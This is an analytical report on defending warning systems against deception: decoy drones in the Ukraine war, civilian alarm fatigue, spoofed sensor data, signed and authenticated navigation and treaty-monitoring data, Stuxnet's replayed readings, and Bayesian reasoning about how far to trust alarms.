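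The share of decoys in more recent attacks is uncertain because published totals often count decoys and weapons together. Rushton (2026), *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, reports figures from Ihnat that Russia launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 propeller-driven ones in October 2026. Owl Insight (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, counted 6,421 drones in night-time attacks in November, 44% of them jet-powered, in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*. Owl Insight thought that decoys were probably few but gave no figure for them. If this judgement is right, Russia now relies less on deception and more on speed.

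Interception rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet-powered drones and stopped 91% of the others in one week in late November. If the others included decoys, the 91% figure can't be used to tell how many armed drones got through.

Decoys are also becoming more like weapons. Ihnat warned that they can carry explosives, and Ukrainian intelligence says that Gerberas can also locate air-defence positions and record where other drones hit, according to Perepechko's *Russian fake drones “Gerbers” have foreign parts*. Rushton reports that a larger version, the Gerbera-2, carries a 25-kilogram warhead and can fly 1,200 kilometres.

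Russia has also made armed drones look more dangerous than they are. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* quotes a Ukrainian defence adviser as saying that some Shaheds now carry mock air-to-air missiles to intimidate pilots and attract the attention of interceptor crews. Observers had seen a Shahed with a real one in late 2025, so pilots can't assume that a missile is fake.

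#### What sorting decoys from weapons is worth

Suppose 100 objects approach, 70 decoys and 30 armed weapons, and the defender has 40 interceptors that can each destroy one object. If the crews cannot tell the objects apart and fire at random, on average they will hit 12 armed weapons and the other 18 will get through.

Now suppose a classifier, either software or a trained observer, sorts the objects first. It rejects 80% of the decoys, but also 5% of the armed weapons by mistake. This removes 56 decoys and an average of 1.5 weapons, leaving 14 decoys and 28.5 weapons. Forty interceptors fired at random among these 42.5 objects will destroy about 27 weapons. Without the classifier, the defender would need about 90 interceptors to destroy as many.

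Sorting also reduces how much the defender spends on shooting at decoys. At $10,000 each, the 70 decoys cost $700,000. When crews fire at random, the decoys absorb 28 interceptors, so the defender spends more on them than the sender spent on the decoys if each interceptor costs more than $25,000. With the classifier, the decoys absorb only about 13, and the break-even price rises to about $53,000. Long-range air-defence missiles cost far more than either figure. The calculation leaves out the damage from the extra weapons that get through, which may be the larger loss.

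With the classifier, about three weapons still get through, roughly half of them because the classifier rejected them. The crews could have shot at the rejected weapons but chose not to, and anyone who trusts the classifier may not warn the people in their path. One rejected object in 38 is armed. If a hit would do $1 million of damage, letting a rejected object pass costs about $26,000 on average, so it is worth shooting down with anything that costs less and is sure to hit. The case for shooting is much stronger if the object is heading towards a power station.

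The sender can also make the classifier less accurate by arming drones that look like decoys, as Russia has done with the Gerbera-2. If the classifier rejected half the armed weapons, the crews would stop only 15 and have 11 interceptors left over. If it rejected 60%, they would do no better than by firing at random.

For these reasons, a classifier should set the order in which crews engage objects, without ruling any out. Sensors should keep tracking the objects it labels as decoys, and crews should use any weapons they have left on those that approach something valuable. Someone also has to examine the wreckage regularly to find out how many supposed decoys were armed, because error rates measured against last month's drones may no longer hold.

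#### Saving the scarce weapons

When an attacker is trying to use up a defender's interceptors, the defender's records show heavy firing, little damage and wreckage without warheads. One useful measure is the number of interceptors fired for each armed weapon destroyed. In the example, it is 3.3 when crews fire at random and 1.5 when they sort the targets first. A rising figure can also mean that crews are missing more often, so it is important to check the wreckage for warheads too.

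The cheapest countermeasure is a rule that reserves scarce missiles for targets that nothing else can stop. It works only if guns, jammers or other cheap weapons can stop the rest. Sebastian and Cotovio estimate that flying NATO fighters against the drones over Poland probably cost tens of thousands of dollars in fuel and maintenance alone.

Ukraine has relied increasingly on interceptor drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that the interceptors' combat flights rose by nearly 55% between February and March 2026, and that by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russian launches then fell, which the paper takes as a sign that Ukraine had gained the advantage.

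Cheap interceptors save expensive ones only as long as they can catch their targets, and Russia responded with faster drones. By the same account, it launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 90.1% to 86.8% between those months, and attributes the fall mainly to newer and faster models.

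Welsch also describes an acute shortage of interceptors against ballistic missiles, which Russia has exploited by making more of those missiles. These figures don't show that decoys caused the shortage. But a crew that fires one of the few remaining Patriot missiles at a foam drone can't use it later against a ballistic missile.

### Making people stop responding

Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to alarms after repeated exposure. An adversary could exploit it by setting off alarms until people ignore them, then attacking. The best evidence on how quickly alarm fatigue can develop in war comes from civilians in Ukraine.

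*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) studied more than 3,000 local air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. The researchers used anonymous location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of Ukraine's connected population. For each alert, they tracked how far the devices moved each minute, from ten minutes before the alert to thirty minutes after. Movement was steady before the alerts and rose sharply afterwards, so people were reacting to the alert and had not already begun to take shelter.

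The reaction was strong from March to June and much weaker from July to September. The researchers tested several explanations for the decline:

- **Sheltering underground.** People might have been going down to a nearby basement instead of running to a distant shelter. In the first months devices did lose height after an alert, but later this effect fell to about zero as well.
- **Sheltering indoors.** People might have been staying at home behind two walls, as the government advised. But the response fell almost as much among people who were at least 100 metres from home or already on the move.
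- **Learning which alerts to ignore.** People might have noticed that many alerts came to nothing. If so, the response should have held up better in places where more alerts had recently been followed by attacks. It fell about as much there as elsewhere.
- **Fatigue.** The researchers compared places by how long they had been under alert in the previous three weeks. At first this made no difference, but later the response fell somewhat more in the places with longer exposure.

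They concluded that fatigue was the main cause. This is plausible but not certain, because nobody assigned alerts at random and places with long alerts differ from others in many ways. Location probably hides some of the effect of fatigue. A volunteer who collects siren data told USAGM that alerts are longer and more frequent near the Russian and Belarusian borders, and Van Dijcke and colleagues found that people closer to the front line responded more strongly.

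The study also estimated that if nobody had moved after alerts, there would have been 1,617 more civilian casualties, or 45% of the number recorded. If some people would have taken shelter even without an alert, the figure falls to 1,269, or 35%. If people had kept responding as they did in the first months, 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties would not have happened. These estimates are less certain than the findings on movement because they assume that the link between movement and casualties early in the war held later too.

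The study measured how repeated alerts affected civilians, whatever caused the alerts. It did not examine fabricated alarms. It counted an alert as "false" if no local attack followed, so a real drone that flew on to another region could have caused a "false" alert. The study is weaker evidence about radar crews, because their superiors can see whether they respond.

Even so, the result matters for deception. If time under alert wears people down regardless of how often attacks follow, an adversary does not need false inputs, because real drones that keep a region under alert all night would have the same effect. Reducing false alarms would then not be enough to restore people's response. This contradicts a common view, summarised in *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea*, that warning fatigue comes from frequent false alarms. The setting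 may explain the difference, since Ukrainians under regular attack have little reason to think that an uneventful alert was a mistake.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion but is much more limited. Ukrainians had heard more than 25,000 air-raid sirens by the end of May 2023, about 1,680 a month across the country. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) reports that few civilians now respond to alerts for Shaheds, although this is a journalist's observation, not a measurement.

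A defender can look for alerts that last for hours without an attack, or for objects that repeatedly do just enough to trigger an alert. These patterns will often have innocent explanations. It is easier to establish that people are responding more slowly or less often, for instance if operators take longer to acknowledge an alarm or fewer people enter shelters. That decline needs attention whether or not someone caused it on purpose.

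The cheapest remedy is to tell people more. During the study, the Ukrainian app gave only the place, type, start and end of an alert. On days when the government also issued a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence, people responded about 50% more strongly to local alerts than to similar alerts around that time. Van Dijcke and colleagues leave open whether such messages would keep working if people received them constantly.

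Shorter alerts over smaller areas would reduce the time people spend under alarm, but could leave out a place that is then attacked. Alerts could also be graded. A participant in a workshop described in *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan* suggested green, yellow and red levels, while participants in an earlier workshop in Japan preferred to send alerts even if some turned out to be false alarms. Grading works better for a drone that takes hours to arrive than for a ballistic missile that takes minutes.

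The Korean study's review of earlier research also advises governments to explain a false alarm afterwards. If the alarm was fabricated, the sender will hear the explanation too. Officials can say that no attack took place and that people were right to take shelter, without revealing which sensor was fooled or how they discovered the deception.

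## Finding where false data can enter and authenticating it

Operators of a warning system usually know what its sensors can detect, but they may never have listed everything else that affects its assessments. A missile-warning centre also depends on clocks, maps, calibration tables, notices of planned space launches and the commands that control its sensors. An adversary can distort an assessment by falsifying only one of these, and may well choose one that nobody checks.

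A defender can find such inputs by working backwards from each response. For every action the system can cause, such as switching on a radar or alerting a headquarters, the defender lists the data that could trigger or prevent it, and then whatever those data depend on. An aircraft's track depends on radar echoes, for example, but also on the radar's record of its own position, which may come from satellite navigation. For each input, the defender asks who could falsify it and records what would show that they had. The list might look like this, starting outside the system and moving inward:

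| Input | Who could falsify it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | Anyone who can put a decoy in view | Wreckage, or another kind of sensor that disagrees |
| Signal reaching the sensor | Anyone with a suitable transmitter in range | Echoes that fail to follow changes in the radar's own signal |
| Identity and position broadcasts | Anyone with a suitable transmitter, including the vehicle's own crew | A ship or aircraft in two places at once, or absent from its reported position |
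| Network | An intruder, or whoever runs the lines | Failed signatures, and missing or repeated message numbers |
| Stored data | Staff, suppliers or an intruder | Differences from a protected copy |
| Commands | Anyone with a stolen password or key | A changed setting with no order to match it |

If the last column is empty for some input, a falsification would leave no trace, so the defender should deal with that input first. The defender should also look for any supplier, password or signal that several inputs depend on. For example, two sensors that take the time from the same satellites can go wrong together.

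### The physical scene

Authentication proves that data came from the stated source and that nobody altered them, but it cannot prove that the object a sensor detects is what it appears to be. A radar tracking a Gerbera drone is measuring a real object correctly, so no check on the radar or its data would reveal that the drone is a decoy. A digital signature on the data would be valid even though the data are misleading.

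The usual protection against decoys is to measure another property of the object. A decoy has to match a real weapon in every property the sensors measure, and each extra property makes the decoy more expensive. A small reflector can give a foam drone a strong radar echo, but not a fighter's speed or heat. A decoy that copies enough properties will still be mistaken for a real weapon.

### The signal reaching the sensor

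The false echoes that created Project PALLADIUM's ghost aircraft entered the radar through its antenna along with the real ones, so encrypting or signing the radar's data would not have exposed them.

The same weakness affects much simpler sensors. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks on the magnetic sensors that measure wheel speed for a car's anti-lock brakes. Earlier research had carried out such an attack on real hardware. In the paper's simulation, a car brakes on ice while a false signal makes one rear wheel appear to turn too slowly, and the car skids off the road.

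One defence works for active sensors, which send out energy and measure what returns. The sensor varies its outgoing signal at random moments and checks whether the incoming signal changes to match. The simplest variation is to stop transmitting briefly. A real echo then stops too, so anything the sensor still receives must come from another source.

An attacker who knows about the defence will try to detect each pause and stop transmitting too. But the attacker's hardware takes time to react, so the sensor can look for a false signal that continues into the pause. Shoukry and colleagues make the sensor's signal weak relative to the surrounding noise, so that the attacker takes longer to detect a change. An attacker who can't react in time has to guess when the pauses will come. If each interval has an even chance of containing a pause, the attacker would guess ten intervals correctly about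 once in a thousand attempts, and twenty about once in a million.

Shoukry and colleagues tested the method on magnetic sensors and RFID tag readers, and only suggest that it could work for radar. Radar is harder to protect because spoofing devices that copy a radar's pulse also copy any random change in it. But a device can't copy an unpredictable pulse before receiving it, so its copies arrive later than an echo from the device itself would. A ghost can therefore appear farther away than the device but not nearer.

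The method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the object the sensor measures. Shoukry and colleagues consider this reasonable even for radar, because altering a sensor's surroundings would be impractical and easy to notice. The assumption fails in war, because an adversary can add a single decoy that returns a correct echo to every challenge. Passive sensors, such as infrared satellites, can't use the method because they emit no probing signal.

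### Identity and position broadcasts

Larger ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and most aircraft broadcast similar information from their transponders. Neither broadcast normally includes proof of who sent it, which is why the Chinese drone over the South China Sea could appear as a Belarusian cargo plane.

In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen* leaving Odesa and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News at the time that webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. A monitoring system that accepted the broadcasts would have recorded two NATO warships approaching a Russian base during a dispute over those waters.

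A defender can compare broadcasts with radar, cameras or satellite images, but these don't cover all of the sea all the time. A ship may also broadcast a false position without its crew knowing, because someone has sent false signals to its satellite navigation receiver. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* reports that a growing number of users, including some in civil aviation, experience errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. The problem is especially common around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

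#### Authenticated satellite navigation

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has let civilian receivers authenticate its navigation data since 24 July 2025. The service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), is free and covers nearly the whole world. According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*, many existing receivers need only new software to use it.

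*OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026) describes the components of OSNMA, Galileo's system for authenticating navigation data. A satellite sends a short tag with its navigation data, which Galileo computes from the data with a secret key. The satellite broadcasts the key only afterwards, and the receiver uses it to compute the tag itself and compare the result with the tag it stored. A forger can receive the key too, but too late to use it. Each key belongs to a mathematical chain that starts from a digitally signed key, so the receiver can also check whether the key is genuine.

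The receiver therefore stores no secret that a thief could extract, but it needs a roughly accurate clock set from another source. If that clock were too far behind, the receiver could accept a tag that a forger had made after the key became public. Each tag has 40 bits, so a random guess would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

OSNMA protects the content of the message, but a receiver calculates its position from the time each signal takes to arrive. Someone who rebroadcasts genuine signals late can shift that position without altering any data. A second service, the Signal Authentication Service, is meant to make this much harder. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that the satellites encrypt part of another signal, and that receivers can download pieces of its code in encrypted form. OSNMA later releases the keys to decrypt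 them. A receiver can then check whether the code was in the signal it recorded, and when it arrived.

On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to find their positions, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026), from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, reports that this was the first time a civilian receiver had authenticated both the navigation data and the distances to the satellites. The service was still in testing that month, and the signal was due to be encrypted on all but three Galileo satellites by the end of the year.

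Most uses of OSNMA so far are civilian. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that all newly registered EU trucks and buses have needed an OSNMA-compatible tachograph since December 2025, and that Romania requires authenticated positioning in new patrol vessels. The Galileo programme also plans to authenticate GPS navigation data.

Neither service protects a receiver against jamming. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) describes a Finnish paper that found strong jamming can overcome and degrade OSNMA. The receiver must then either do without a position or use signals it can't authenticate, and an adversary may be jamming it to make it use those signals. A warning system should therefore record which of its positions and times were authenticated, and keep a good clock of its own for periods when none are.

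### Networks

A sensor's data usually have to travel over lines and through computers that other people may control. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) describes a laboratory test in which researchers intercepted data from common seismic instruments and satellite navigation receivers. They obtained valid usernames for the seismic instruments, and a username and password for the navigation receiver. With a password, an attacker could change the time in the data, the name of the station or how often it took measurements.

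These changes could mislead a monitoring network even if no one fakes an earthquake or explosion. Analysts locate a seismic event from the times at which different stations detect it, so a false time can lead them to put a real event in the wrong place.

#### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets the receiver find out whether anyone has changed the data on the way:

1. The sensor turns its measurement into digital data and adds its station number, the time and a message number.
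2. A chip inside the sensor reduces all this to a short string of digits, called a hash. Even a tiny change to the data would produce a different hash.
3. The chip combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the sensor. The result is the signature.
4. The sensor sends the data in readable form with the signature attached.
5. The receiver computes the hash of the data that arrived and uses the sensor's public key to check that the signature matches.
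6. The receiver checks that the station, time and message number are the ones it expects.

The defender can give the public key to anyone, because it can check signatures but can't make them. A faster method uses one shared secret key for both tasks. Mukhortova compares the two methods for inspections under the nuclear test-ban treaty. Both can detect tampering, but anyone who can check a message with a shared key could also have written it, so only the digital signature prevents the sender from later denying that a message was genuine.

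#### A sensor on the territory of the state it watches

These methods owe much to a problem that arose in the early 1970s at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that Sandia was working on seismic stations to check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The stations would stand on Soviet territory, so the United States had to be sure that the Soviet Union couldn't forge the data. The Soviet Union also had to be able to read everything the stations sent, so that the United States couldn't use the stations to pass on other information.

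The usual military method met only the American requirement. The sender opened a sealed packet, added the secret characters it contained to the message, and encrypted both. The method worked only if outsiders couldn't read the message, because otherwise an enemy could have taken the secret characters from a genuine message and attached them to a false one.

Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise in 1972. The station would send its data in readable form, followed by a short code computed from the whole message with a secret key. The hosts could read the data immediately, but the code would look like random digits and might contain a hidden message. After the transmission, the United States would give them the key so they could confirm that it produced those digits. Releasing the key earlier would have let the hosts forge a message, which is also why Galileo delays releasing its keys.

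To hide a message, the United States would have had to find a key that turned the seismic data into the digits it wanted. The hosts would have had to solve the same mathematical problem to work out the key and forge data, so both sides could trust the system for the same reason. The designers could also use a new key for each block of data, which would cut the time the hosts had to take the code on trust to little more than a signal's round trip to a satellite.

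Public-key cryptography, which researchers first described openly a few years later, removed the wait. The United States could seal a private key in the borehole with the seismometer, so that tampering would destroy the key, and give the hosts the public key in advance. The hosts could then read each message before it left the country but could not forge one.

But the United States would have known the private key, so it could have forged messages. If it had accused the Soviet Union of a secret test, the Soviets could have replied that the Americans had made up the evidence. This would have mattered much more if the United States wanted to convince the United Nations or its allies than if its only response was to leave the treaty.

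Simmons's solution was to have the United States, the host and at least one third party each install its own signing equipment. Each would sign the data in turn, so a forger would need every key. If the host published its key to disown a message, the other signatures would still show that the message was genuine. If all the other parties conspired against the United States, it would still know which messages were genuine but couldn't prove it. In a later paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons wrote that each participant "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed".

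Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, explains why the sensor package also had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. If an official had known the key, a state might have disowned a signature by saying that the official had defected. To guard against hidden features, one side could build several devices and let the other choose some to dismantle. If one of ten devices had been altered, opening five would give a 50% chance of finding it, and if two had been altered, the chance of finding at least one would be nearly 80%.

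Even a valid signature on accurate data can carry a hidden message. Some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same message, so the sender can choose among them according to a secret code. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed that the hidden message could be as long as the visible one.

Information hidden in signatures could have undermined an American arms-control proposal of the late 1970s. As Anderson recounts, the United States planned to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have signed a yes-or-no answer about whether a missile was there, and the total would have shown that the Americans weren't cheating. But ten hidden bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 silos, so a sensor could have revealed which silo it was in. The remedy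 is a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message. A state that hosts an ally's warning radar may also want assurance that the signatures on its data carry no hidden information.

#### Treaty monitoring today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, but its monitoring network is running. A Sandia paper from the same year, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations.

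Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network authenticates its data. A security device at each station generates its own private key and signs the data. The network's data centre checks the signatures and excludes data that fail the check from event detection. Switches report whether anyone has opened the vaults. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare it with the rest of the network. These comparisons can expose false data even when the signature is valid.

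If the data centre rejects data without a valid signature, anyone who can corrupt a station's data in transit can stop the centre from using that station. A failed forgery could therefore still hide a real explosion, so the centre also needs to investigate failed signatures. The centre is another weak point because every station depends on it. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) identified it as a potential single point of failure.

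Signatures also can't reveal that someone altered the sensor before it signed anything. Simmons avoided this problem by assuming that the measurements were sound. In the borehole stations, the seismometers sat in a steel tube under concrete and would probably have detected anyone digging towards them. Portable inspection equipment lacks this protection. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) points out that under New START, the 2010 US–Russian arms treaty, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and stored it between uses.

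Differential fuzz testing feeds many varied inputs to a suspect device and a trusted copy, then compares the results. It can find tampering only if one of the inputs triggers the altered behaviour. Johnston, Timmons and Warner doubt that seals and standard encryption are enough for nuclear monitoring, because an intruder who gets inside the equipment may be able to read its keys. They propose a different cipher, meant to give good protection even after an undetected intrusion.

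#### Replayed recordings

An attacker can also deceive a system by recording a genuine message and resending it later. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges were fragile, and a protection system kept the gas pressure inside them from rising too far.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) found that an early version of Stuxnet took control of the computers running that protection system and placed itself between the sensors and the plant's own software. Before raising the pressure, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it played in a loop throughout the attack. The operators' screens and any automatic alarms received these old readings. The plant's own software kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect.

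Stuxnet's later attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors, suspended the plant's control software, which then stopped updating the speed in the computer's memory. Any display that read the memory would have shown the last normal value. Because the speed hardly varied in normal operation, an unchanging figure would have looked right. Many accounts say that Stuxnet used the recording in this attack too, but Langner calls that the most common technical mistake about the malware.

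Time stamps and message numbers protect against both tricks. The receiver can reject a message whose number it has already seen and raise an alarm if new readings stop arriving. It can also send the sensor an unpredictable number and require the next signed message to include it, which proves that the sensor produced the message after the request. This check is useful where the sensor gets its time from satellite navigation signals, which an adversary may also be able to falsify.

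But such checks work only if the data are signed before they reach anything the attacker controls. Stuxnet was inside the controllers, so if the controllers had added the time and signature, they would have put a fresh time and a valid signature on old readings. The sensor, or a sealed device attached to it, has to sign the data.

Even if data is unsigned, a system can check it for repetition. Real measurements contain small random variations that almost never recur exactly, whereas a 21-second loop repeats about 171 times an hour. A longer recording, or one with noise added, would be harder to spot. *NoiSense* (2017) describes a stronger check that uses each sensor's distinctive noise as a fingerprint. Because a recording would contain the right fingerprint, the system also makes a new physical change to what the sensor is measuring and checks that the change appears in the data. An attacker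 could learn to imitate the change, but this would take time.

Langner adds that staff at Natanz could have discovered the speed attack by ear. The attack slowed at least 164 centrifuges almost to a stop and then brought them back up to speed, which anyone in the hall without ear protection should have noticed. Stuxnet couldn't alter this evidence because the noise didn't pass through the infected computers.

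### Stored data

Warning systems compare new measurements with stored data, such as calibration tables, lists of friendly aircraft and the known features of missiles. Changing the stored data can alter an assessment even if every new measurement arrives intact.

Stuxnet probably did this as well. Separate devices at Natanz opened valves when the pressure rose, and the attackers had to prevent that. Langner suspects that the malware overwrote the calibration that turned each sensor's electrical signal into a pressure reading. The devices would then have treated any signal as normal pressure. Signing the sensor's raw signal would not have helped, because the error would have arisen when a device interpreted it.

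Defenders can sign stored files, keep a copy offline and compare the two regularly. They can also apply a known input to a sensor and check that the system reports the right value. The same precautions apply to data that train or feed an AI system. Recordings of military exercises need their own signed label, since a realistic simulated attack may look exactly like a real one.

Signatures on files are only as trustworthy as the people and computers that hold the keys. The later version of Stuxnet used stolen digital certificates to make its files look like legitimate driver software, and Windows accepted them. Defenders therefore need to be able to cancel a stolen key quickly and find everything signed with it since the theft. People with legitimate access can also enter false information. Anderson mentions forged waste records at Sellafield, Britain's main nuclear reprocessing site. A signature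 on such a record would help investigators identify who made it, but wouldn't show that it was false.

### Commands

A command can change what a warning system detects by recalibrating a sensor, pointing it elsewhere or switching it off. At Natanz, the later version of Stuxnet sent false speed commands to the centrifuge motors. Anderson estimates that it damaged about 1,000 of Iran's 4,700 centrifuges, although Langner cautions that some of the plant's problems in 2009 may have had other causes.

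The test-ban network signs its commands, including requests to calibrate an instrument or change a key, in the same way as its data, and each station must authenticate remote commands before acting on them. Someone must also check that the safeguard is in use. Anderson reports a claim by Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer, that Strategic Air Command kept the authorisation codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. Others say that the code set to zeros was a different one.

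Intruders can also steal keys stored on computers. The Arms Control Association's *The New Synergy Between Arms Control and Nuclear Command and Control* proposes not storing nuclear launch codes at all. Instead, a chip with tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy would generate each code when needed, and only a matching device in the weapon could interpret it. Stealing the contents of a computer's memory would then be useless, but someone who could use the genuine chip might still issue an order.

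Splitting a code between several people reduces that risk. Anderson explains a geometric way to do this. The secret code is the point where a line crosses an axis, and each officer receives a different point on the line. An officer with one point learns nothing about the code, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Any two points fix the line and therefore the code. The same method can require three people if the secret lies on a plane. There must be enough officers for two to remain available after combat losses, and nobody should inherit a second point when a colleague dies.

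This stops one disloyal officer or thief from issuing a command. It protects much less against a false alarm, because officers who see the same false data may all agree to act on it.

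## Deciding how far to believe an alarm

An officer facing an alarm has to judge how likely it is that an attack is under way. The answer depends on how reliable the sensors are, how rare attacks are, and how likely it is that someone has falsified the data.

### One alarm, then two

Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, or roughly one attack a century. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour in 10,000, a little less than once a year. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance of a nuclear attack. The calculation is easiest to follow for 100 million such hours:

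1. An attack happens in 100 of those hours.
2. The sensor detects 99 of the 100 attacks.
3. In the remaining hours, which still number almost 100 million, it gives about 10,000 false alarms.
4. That makes 10,099 alarms, of which 99 are real. Dividing 99 by 10,099 gives 0.98%, so one alarm means about a 1% chance of attack.

The sensor misses only one attack in a hundred, but about 99% of its alarms are false because hours without an attack far outnumber hours with one.

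A second sensor with the same rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, would detect 98 of the 99 attacks that the first detected. It would also give a false alarm in one in 10,000 of the hours when the first did, which is one hour in all. Both sensors would therefore report an attack at the same time in 99 hours, and 98 of those reports would be real, so two alarms would mean a 99% chance of attack.

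If the second sensor detects nothing, that is just as informative. It would detect nothing in one of the 99 attacks and in 9,999 of the 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that the attack is real is about one in 10,000. But this holds only if the second sensor could already have detected the attack, and a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

Using odds makes it easier to try other numbers. An alarm is 9,900 times as likely during an attack as at other times (0.99 divided by 0.0001), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. Odds of one to a million become about one to 100 after the first alarm and 98 to one after the second.

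### When someone may have fabricated both alarms

Suppose also that in any hour there is a 1 in 100,000 chance, or about once in eleven years, that someone fabricates the inputs to both sensors well enough to set off both alarms. In 100 million hours this happens 1,000 times. Both alarms now sound in 98 hours because of an attack, in one hour by coincidence and in 1,000 hours because of a fabrication. The chance of an attack after two alarms therefore falls from 99% to 98/1,099, or about 9%.

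Better sensors would hardly help. Even if both sensors detected every attack and never gave an accidental false alarm, there would be 100 real double alarms and 1,000 fabricated ones, so a double alarm would still have a 9% chance of being real.

A third sensor that the deceiver cannot reach helps a great deal, even if it is mediocre. Suppose it misses one attack in ten and gives a false alarm in one hour in 100. It would confirm 88 of the 98 attacks but only about 10 of the 1,000 fabrications, so three alarms would mean about a 90% chance of attack. If the deceiver can reach the third sensor too, a third alarm adds almost no evidence. A defender with two good sensors therefore usually gains more by adding a cheap, separately protected one than by improving the first two.

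### How a crisis changes the answer

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so the same alarms deserve more belief. The table repeats the calculation for three levels of danger. In the last column, fabrication becomes more likely at the same rate as attack.

| Chance of attack per hour | One alarm, no deception | Two alarms, no deception | Two alarms, fabrication at 1 in 100,000 | Two alarms, fabrication ten times as likely as attack |
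|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 49% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99.99% | 91% | 9% |

In a crisis, a commander who accounts for the higher risk of attack but not the higher risk of deception would be 91% confident that two alarms meant a real attack. But a fabricated attack would also be most useful during a crisis to someone who wanted to start a war. If deception and attack become more likely by the same factor, the commander should trust two alarms no more in a crisis than on a quiet day.

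*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how false alarms could lead to war between the United States and Russia. Its *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) relies on Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD, during the Cold War, in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two were enough for "high confidence". In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so an alarm from one type of sensor could be enough.

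In the example, a single alarm means a 99% chance of attack only if intelligence has already raised the chance to about 1% an hour, which adds up to 21% a day. If intelligence raises the chance only to one in 10,000 an hour, a single alarm means a 50% chance of attack. Intelligence is also a poor substitute for a second sensor if the same adversary could have planted it, or if analysts became more worried because of earlier alarms.

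Blair also reported that NORAD worried about saboteurs, and that in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack. If an attacker would disable a given radar half the time, and the radar fails for ordinary reasons in one hour in 1,000, an outage multiplies the odds of an attack by 500. That is far less than the factor of 9,900 for an alarm, so a rule that counts the two equally gives the outage too much weight. Under such a rule, someone who wanted to provoke a response could supply half of the confirmation by disabling a sensor.

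Russian practice appears similar in some respects. According to Barrett and colleagues, once Russian forces are on high alert, satellites may matter less and radars alone can produce an attack warning, although operators may apply stricter criteria and track the targets for longer.

Nobody has good data for the inputs to these calculations. Barrett and colleagues found no applicable historical case for estimating the probability that leaders would launch after mistaken signs of attack in a crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

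### Independent confirmation in missile warning

In missile warning, satellites and radars can confirm each other because satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to a satellite, but it gives a radar no object to track.

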